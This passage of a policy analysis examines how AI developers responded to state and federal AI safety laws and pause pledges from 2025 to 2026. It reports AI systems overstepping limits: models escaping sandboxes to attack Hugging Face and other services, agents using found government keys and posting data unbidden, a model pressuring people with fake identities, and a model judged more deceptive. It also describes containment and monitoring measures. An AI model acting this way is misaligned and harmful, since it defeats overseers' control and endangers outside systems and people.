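Not every change helped developers, as the last row shows. Developers below the revenue threshold, whom the July amendments would have exempted, also became subject to some lighter duties. Opponents were partly undoing recent additions, since the July 8 text included neither the audits nor the $10 million maximum.

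The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations made the opponents' best argument, that disclosures could expose sensitive information to criminals and foreign adversaries. This is a reasonable objection to publishing assessments of unreleased models, but the associations also objected to sending the state confidential summaries every three months. They called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation.

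The committee counted the higher revenue threshold as a concession, yet the same associations complained that the bill exempted smaller developers. They cited China's DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a risky model. Large developers gain nothing from an exemption for their smaller rivals, so the complaint is consistent with wanting to spread the law's costs. It also had independent support from Newsom's expert working group, which had given the same warning. The group's report doesn't explain why the bill lost its audits, since the committee noted that the audits matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

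Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weaker text to technology industry lobbying. Tracing who won which changes is harder than it was for SB 1047, when anyone could compare Anthropic's letter with the amendments that followed. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a legislative committee disclosed no records of direct communication with Senator Wiener or his staff, and Wiener indicated that November that he couldn't recall key details of the last-minute changes.

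Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after legislators last amended it before the hearing. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic argued that the bill would require what it and several rivals already did, and that without the bill, competition could push developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. These arguments fit a company that wants the law to be modelled on its own practices and to bind its rivals.

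The date of Anthropic's endorsement doesn't show whether it would have supported the July version, but the endorsement suggests it didn't want all of the cuts. Anthropic asked for developers to give more detail about their tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. Legislators had recently removed the attorney general's power to update one of those rules.

### A tested model or a ceiling?

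CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for lawmakers. The strictest approaches failed, and the more modest ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but none of the newer bills include this requirement. New York's RAISE Act lost a ban on releasing high-risk models and a requirement for outside evaluation. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the final law allows up to $1 million, the same as California's.

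CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a less controversial text, the New York and Massachusetts bills quickly moved towards it. This is plausible, but the comparison covers only six bills. By its end in June 2026, only SB 1047 had clearly failed, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending. The evidence is mostly about provisions that legislators removed rather than bills they rejected.

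On a favourable reading, company frameworks gave lawmakers a tested model to work from, since they could see that large developers had written such documents and stayed in business. According to CSIS, governments and companies developed their rules together, often with advice from the same academics and campaigners.

On a less favourable reading, the frameworks limited how much a law would require. This fits Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which a leading firm's early commitment results in a weaker rule.

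How the laws treat dangerous models helps decide between these readings. Most company frameworks already included conditions for halting deployment. If legislators had copied common practice, they would have required developers to hold back models that failed a safety test. Neither California's law nor New York's requires this. On this point the laws demand less than most of the companies had promised, which suggests that the companies were willing to publish the promise but that the industry did not want a court to enforce it.

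The Illinois law shows that the rules can become stricter. It mandates yearly independent audits, a requirement that California had dropped less than a year before. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues graded had scored zero even on internal auditing.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies could also ask the federal government to block state laws through preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Insurance Journal (2025) reported in March that OpenAI wanted the government to offer preemption to companies that voluntarily let the US AI Safety Institute review their models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". This was an unusually open description of forestalling, since OpenAI was proposing to exchange a voluntary safety measure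 for protection from state laws.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The moratorium would have required nothing of developers in return. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Any developer that had hoped Congress would make SB 53 irrelevant now had to take the bill seriously, which may help explain the lobbying over its details that summer. But companies had lobbied just as hard over SB 1047, when no moratorium was in prospect.

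In December 2025 President Trump tried again with an executive order. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so developers still had to obey SB 53 unless a court or Congress intervened. Anthropic published its compliance framework on December 19, about a week after the order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month. Illinois passed its law the following year. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from introducing bills, but that would leave little public evidence.

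Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to CSIS, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and create federal duties built around the same core elements as the state laws. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the 269-page draft immediately set off an argument about preemption.

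The moratorium would have removed the threat of state legislation without replacing it, while this draft would replace state duties with federal ones. A developer that expects the draft to pass has a reason to put off work that only one state requires, but not to abandon its safety framework, which it would need under either system.

### Money in elections

Some AI executives and investors tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation of AI, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Anthropic instead gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,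 which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The fund's initial commitments were a hundred times the largest fine SB 53 allows for a violation. Its donors can't have been worried mainly about that fine, and probably feared stricter laws later. Their spending is evidence that they took the states seriously, but it may also have made the states less of a threat, because a legislator who watches a colleague face an expensive hostile campaign may decide not to sponsor a bill. Election spending is a substitute for forestalling laws through better safety practices, since a company can use it to make a law less likely without changing how it builds or tests its models.

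### OpenAI's federal blueprint

By mid-2026 OpenAI was offering much more in exchange for preemption. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, called for "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress then adopts those on which they agree. It named the California, New York and Illinois measures as the foundation, although OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Under the plan:

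- large developers would hire an outside auditor every year;
- the most capable models would undergo a federal evaluation before public release;
- Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

The evaluator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. It could recommend protections but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

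In March 2025 OpenAI offered only voluntary reviews. Over the next fifteen months, California and New York passed laws, and Congress failed to stop them. OpenAI's later offer went further, as one would expect if these laws had strengthened the states' position. But the models had also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. OpenAI may have offered more because it had become more worried about such abilities.

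OpenAI's blueprint fits the template motive best. The company had published its own compliance framework five days earlier, so a federal law based on SB 53 would require much of what it had just prepared. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the blueprint appeared a day after a White House order on frontier AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders. The preemption clause is explained by OpenAI's interest in forestalling stricter state laws. The audits would also impose costs on rivals. Early compliance explains little, because there was no federal law to prepare for yet.

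The proposal seems to have closely followed OpenAI's circumstances at the time. The blueprint would have required companies to report critical incidents involving deployed models. OpenAI asked California to extend its law to training and testing only after the attack on Hugging Face the next month, which came from models under test.

Some executives wanted legislation for a reason outside the four motives. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, described AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation but now considered his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A company that fears sudden orders may prefer even a demanding statute, because it can plan for one. OpenAI's blueprint came out ten days before the export directive,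 so that directive can't have prompted it.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

The four motives describe companies and fit employees poorly. A researcher doesn't pay a company's fines or write its compliance documents, though one who owns shares may gain if a law burdens competitors. The letter is better evidence of what many staff believed than of corporate strategy. It is also evidence of a source of pressure that exists with or without a bill. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's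 safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the same practice.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei asked for stronger regulation as 2026 went on. In June he proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he also wanted a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. Two years earlier, Anthropic had asked California to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and to limit fines imposed before any harm occurred.

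On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Altman agreed within hours. On September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Amodei did not treat it as a substitute for legislation. His second essay, on November 30, outlined a law with five parts:

1. compulsory risk assessments;
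2. outside testing and audits;
3. evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's;
4. a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI;
5. government power over the pace of frontier development.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training or releasing a model, and argued that only a law could make every developer comply.

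David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but that many businesses with small, specialised models can't. Sacks had made a similar accusation earlier. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported in September that he had suggested someone "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had drawn attention to AI reform.

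Whether the law would hurt small businesses depends on whom it covers. Congress could reserve the heaviest duties for large companies, as SB 53 does. That would answer much of Sacks's objection but leave a gap in coverage, because safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter, as VandeHei and Allen point out.

The charge of regulatory capture fits audits better than it fits the waiting period. An audit costs a rich company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a poor one. A waiting period most hurts the company with the best model, which gives up the most useful research tool. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. If every American developer had to wait, Anthropic might keep its lead over them, but Chinese companies outside the law could catch up.

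In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy, partly because it found the strictest requirements hard to meet alone, and by June it was asking for a law that would bind everyone. A company that wanted to impose costs on its rivals might act this way, but so would one that sincerely thought the precautions necessary and couldn't take them alone.

Amodei's plan asks for more than any American law requires, so a desire to forestall legislation is a poor explanation for it, except in a narrow sense. He opposes a general pause in AI development, and a moderate law might reduce support for one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but wanted developers to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China.

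Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception of Amodei's essay outside Anthropic as chilly. But Altman and Brockman also proposed shared limits that same day on how far AI may surpass humans, under which developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

The political timing suits a company that wants its proposals to become the template for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and that their leaders have supported AI legislation, although Trump has dismissed calls for it. Amodei published his outline four weeks after the election, when the new majority would be deciding what to introduce. But he had already called for a law allowing models to be blocked in June, when Republicans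 controlled Congress and such a law was much less likely.

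## Pause pledges and release decisions in 2026

The AI safety laws that US states had passed by 2026 require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but not to stop training or releasing a model they can't make safe. Companies had voluntarily promised to stop, and could withdraw that promise. Anthropic withdrew the best-known pause pledge on February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Later that year, OpenAI twice paused training on its most capable models, though none of those laws required it.

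### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their abilities outran its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), drops that requirement and separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

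Anthropic still promises unconditionally to maintain at least its current safeguards against helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The change affects future models. For example, GovAI notes that the old policy committed Anthropic to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, while the new policy only recommends this for the industry.

The company still promises to delay development in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

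1. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
2. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

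These promises leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to a highly capable model, but only two of the rivals have strong safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and one rival lacks strong safeguards. A law that forced that rival to adopt them could bring the second promise back into effect.

The old pledge also allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, also let it loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. According to GovAI, the main change from the old pledge is that Anthropic used to start from strict measures it could relax if rivals were careless, and now starts from looser ones it will tighten if rivals are careful. OpenAI's clause on rivals, from April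 2025, still follows the older approach.

Anthropic's policy now requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals that it calls non-binding. GovAI found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic sets the goals and mostly judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances.

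### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone would not make AI safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew its promise to pause before it had to honour it.

The company also found that its tests rarely produced a clear result. Anthropic said its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low. But a large laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act. It also cited the research organisation RAND, which considers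 protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Only the third reason, the "anti-regulatory political climate", concerns legislation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, played it down in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change did not come from a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely, which he considered old news. He had argued for the revision for about a year, mainly because he thought the old design was flawed. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or limiting the company's models almost as severely. The policy therefore gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold.

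Even so, hopes of regulation were part of the original plan. Karnofsky had wanted company policies to become a floor for future laws if political support was strong, and expected them to be the best available protection if it was weak. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a defender of the earlier policy wrote that the case for such policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that this now looked extremely unlikely. Another commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time.

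Under the forestalling theory, a company drops a burdensome promise when it has less reason to fear a law. Anthropic's account is closer to the opposite, that it had less reason to hope for a law that would bind its rivals. Both explanations predict that the company would drop the pledge when regulation became less likely, but they differ on whether it would still want regulation afterward. By June Anthropic was asking for a demanding federal law, which a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not do. This suggests that the prospect of legislation can encourage a company to keep a voluntary promise even when it welcomes the law.

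The old policy is also some evidence that a promise can change conduct without a law behind it. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and a published requirement gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, but his account is more believable because he also doubted whether this particular goal had been worth all the effort.

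### The retreat spread beyond Anthropic

In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous limits. Some had made their promises conditional on competitors' actions. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse course.

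OpenAI and Google DeepMind loosened their promises in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic did so afterwards, so a single drop in the threat of legislation can't explain all these changes. All three companies faced strong competition throughout, and the wording of the new conditions also suggests that competition influenced the changes.

By mid-2026 the companies were more willing to talk about pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, each call depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause. A developer that endorses a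 pause on those terms gives up very little until governments or rivals make an agreement possible.

### Did disclosure laws weaken the pledges?

SB 53 did not legally require Anthropic to keep its pause pledge or give the company a legal reason to delete it immediately. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance framework, and its voluntary policy defines catastrophic risk differently.

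There is a better case that disclosure partly replaced the pledge. GovAI observed that the information in the new Risk Reports broadly matches what SB 53 and the EU's code require developers to report, so Anthropic could reuse much of the work. Anthropic also wrote that its roadmap of public but non-binding goals borrows from the transparency approach it had promoted for AI legislation. Much like SB 53, its voluntary policy now has the company describe its plans and let outsiders judge them. But Anthropic helped shape that approach before it became law, so the resemblance doesn't show that the law changed the company's mind. Anthropic could also have published Risk Reports while keeping the pledge.

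SB 53 may have made it riskier for Anthropic to leave its pause pledge in place. If the company had put the pledge in its compliance framework, California could have fined it for failing to pause. Keeping the pledge in the voluntary policy avoided most of that risk, but the law's ban on misleading statements still applied. Anthropic's leaders came to expect that the company would reach thresholds whose requirements it could not meet without a long pause, and they no longer thought such a pause wise. Leaving the pledge in place after that could have led to an accusation that they never meant to honour it.

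There is no direct evidence that the risk of fines or lawsuits worried Anthropic or Karnofsky. Neither mentioned it as a reason for the revision, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change months before SB 53 passed. The law's penalties therefore can't have started the revision, although they could have made it more attractive.

### Delays and withdrawals from June to October

Developers also delayed, restricted or withdrew models in 2026. These decisions are better evidence of what developers do than the wording of a pledge, and most have a fairly clear immediate cause.

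| 2026 | Decision | Immediate cause | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic withdraws two models | Government order | National security |
| Early summer | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | Government request | The request |
| After the July attack | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Incident, then an internal test | Safer training environments |
| August to early September | OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra | Internal test | Its own Preparedness Framework |
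| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation | Incident | Need for more safeguards |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test | The company's alignment standards |

No proposed law was the immediate cause of any of the six decisions. The threat of one could still have made a company more cautious, so the circumstances of each decision matter.

### Orders and requests from Washington

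In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In August, TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reported that the administration was still shaping its rules for reviewing models. In November, The Information reported that officials were refusing to release information about the framework.

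The administration also showed that it could act without a framework. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos system with added safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw it and one other model. Both became available again on July 1. Because Anthropic was obeying an order issued under existing law, the withdrawal is not evidence of how a company responds to a bill.

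OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 is more revealing, because the government only asked it to. By then OpenAI had seen officials take a rival's best models off the market within days of release. Under Álvarez Ugarte's broad definition, a request from officials who have just used that power is a threat even if they never mention a penalty. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

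This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer restricting a model because of what a government might do next. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution, though, since it had treated its models as highly capable at hacking since February. It also faced a possible executive order or directive, which officials could issue immediately, rather than a bill. A bill takes months to pass, and a company can lobby for amendments or a veto in the meantime. OpenAI had much less time and fewer ways to resist, so its response is a poor guide to the effect of pending legislation.

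### OpenAI's first pause and the delay of Astra

Immediately after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored this work piece by piece. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, also disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued and that the escaped models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

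OpenAI had a second reason to slow down after testing its next model, Astra. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could find unknown security flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. TNW said OpenAI was possibly the first leading developer to slow one of its own models over the risk of hacking.

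The Future of Life Institute had criticised OpenAI and three other companies for weakening their pause pledges, but what remained of OpenAI's pledge still affected a major product. When OpenAI explained the product's delay, it did not invoke its option to lower safeguards if a rival had released a comparably dangerous model. Evidently, a weakened pledge can still matter when a model clearly crosses a threshold.

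OpenAI changed its practices as well as its documents. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. It required stronger isolation for research involving Astra and kept many projects on hold until they met the new standard. It also built a trap to see whether models would try to break into surrounding systems, using the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the July attack. Without its normal safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did.

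OpenAI nevertheless judged its own compliance, and decided that its safeguards were good enough to resume a large training run for future versions of Astra and to put Astra on sale. It restarted that run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. It also allowed some other work on Astra to continue under stricter controls.

In its August statement, OpenAI gave the attack and the test result as the reasons for the slowdown. Neither that statement nor the September one mentioned a law or a bill, whereas in May OpenAI had cited California's law and the EU's code as the reason for its compliance framework. A company may prefer to credit its own sense of responsibility when it delays a product, so its silence about legislation doesn't prove that legislation played no part. But the order of events supports OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI restricted its models immediately after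 the attack. On August 10, *OpenAI tightens controls* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, reported that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill because of recent incidents. The same events thus prompted both the pause and the work on the bill. The bill could have influenced how much OpenAI said in public a week later, but it is a poor explanation for the first restrictions.

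Anthropic's behaviour also counts against legislation as the main cause. It faced much the same possible laws, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its safeguards prevented behaviour that might require a similar pause. Incidents alone don't explain the difference either, because other developers had them too. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities to pressure people into approving malicious code, and Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked an outside system. But OpenAI had both a more serious attack and a model at its highest threshold.

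Some limits on access had nothing to do with safety, so a simple count of restrictions would overstate developers' caution. In September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

### The September pause and the shelved model

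Siddiqui also reported that, after warnings from former researchers and several resignations, Sam Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff, preferably one coordinated with rival developers. OpenAI soon paused alone, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1.

News reports connected this pause with different incidents. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) said an agent in a training run had got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that news of the halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved oddly on federal websites that summer. In one case, agents collecting data from the Department of Education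 found developer keys that gave access to it, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Condon mentioned pressure from lawmakers to slow down, but President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", so fear of a new federal law is a weak explanation for the pause. California's influence is harder to rule out, because Governor Newsom had signed an executive order on AI safety on September 18, two days before the pause began, and the attorney general was investigating the July attack. However, an agent had just reached the internet, which gave OpenAI an urgent reason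 to stop regardless of any action by California.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

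SB 53 sets no minimum score for such tests, so the company held the model back under a standard it had set for itself. Fear of lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, since the state was already investigating what the company had done with an earlier model.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can also delay a model's release, and it has used that authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises the company's restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said during a trial between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. The quoted testimony doesn't name the models, so these delays may have come before the events of the summer.

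### New reviews and California's new proposals

During the September pause, OpenAI began to set out more general rules for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

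On November 18 OpenAI described its protections for three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. It now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI trains models offline and automatically stops the work if it detects that one has gone online. Staff can also halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

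California published recommendations for stricter rules the same day. Newsom's September order had brought together a group of experts, asked how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models, and told agencies to speed up work on two new laws. One of them, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. The recommendations, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would:

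- have the state, rather than companies, set minimum safety standards;
- require independent testing throughout training, development and release;
- expand incident reporting, and require verified plans for containing and shutting down models;
- let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

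These proposals would remove the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each developer choose the promises that the state then enforces. They would also revive the shutdown requirement from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. None of them is law yet, and the legislature would have to pass most of them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign.

OpenAI's measures and the recommendations both cover the whole life of a model and include a way to stop it quickly. The July attack is a simpler explanation for this similarity than the threat of a law. OpenAI had begun isolating its research systems and expanding its monitoring by August, before the governor's order, and California's officials cited similar escapes as the reason for their proposals. The state's announcement also doesn't include the 35-second limit or any other distinctive detail that OpenAI might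 have copied. Still, Newsom had asked about shutdowns in September, so OpenAI could have been preparing for a law or trying to show that it didn't need one.

There is clearer evidence that OpenAI's attitude to legislation changed. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four California bills, including SB 813 and AB 1405. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could help only by persuading the governor to sign them.

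Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had lobbied against it in 2025. This omission is a reason to compare what a company says it supported with what it did while the bill's passage was uncertain.

OpenAI kept asking for collective limits through the autumn. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed slowing development through both agreements among companies and government action. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarised a newer proposal, in which OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Anthropic had given the same argument in February for dropping its pledge. OpenAI's two pauses show that a company can stop alone for a few weeks, but they tell us less about a pause lasting years, which Karnofsky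 feared Anthropic's old policy might require.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stricter bill in September. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw both AI far more capable than humans and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

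Even a small chance of such a law could give a developer a reason to act, because the cost would be enormous. But a voluntary slowdown of a few weeks is unlikely to satisfy people who want to stop advanced development altogether, and it might influence only undecided legislators.

The bill can't have caused the training pause that OpenAI announced in August, because its sponsors had not yet introduced it. The bill might have added to the pressure in September, but the reasons OpenAI gave were about safeguards, and a Republican Congress was unlikely to pass a ban that the president opposed.

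A narrower version may become a more serious threat. In November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which Democrats will control, though Trump could still veto it. California's recommendations cover the same subject. Lehane had already written that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". By his account no developer can do it yet, so neither that promise nor a ban limited to full autonomy would restrict OpenAI much for now. But the company plans to build automated researchers that work under human supervision, and a law that covered those systems would restrict work it considers central to its future.
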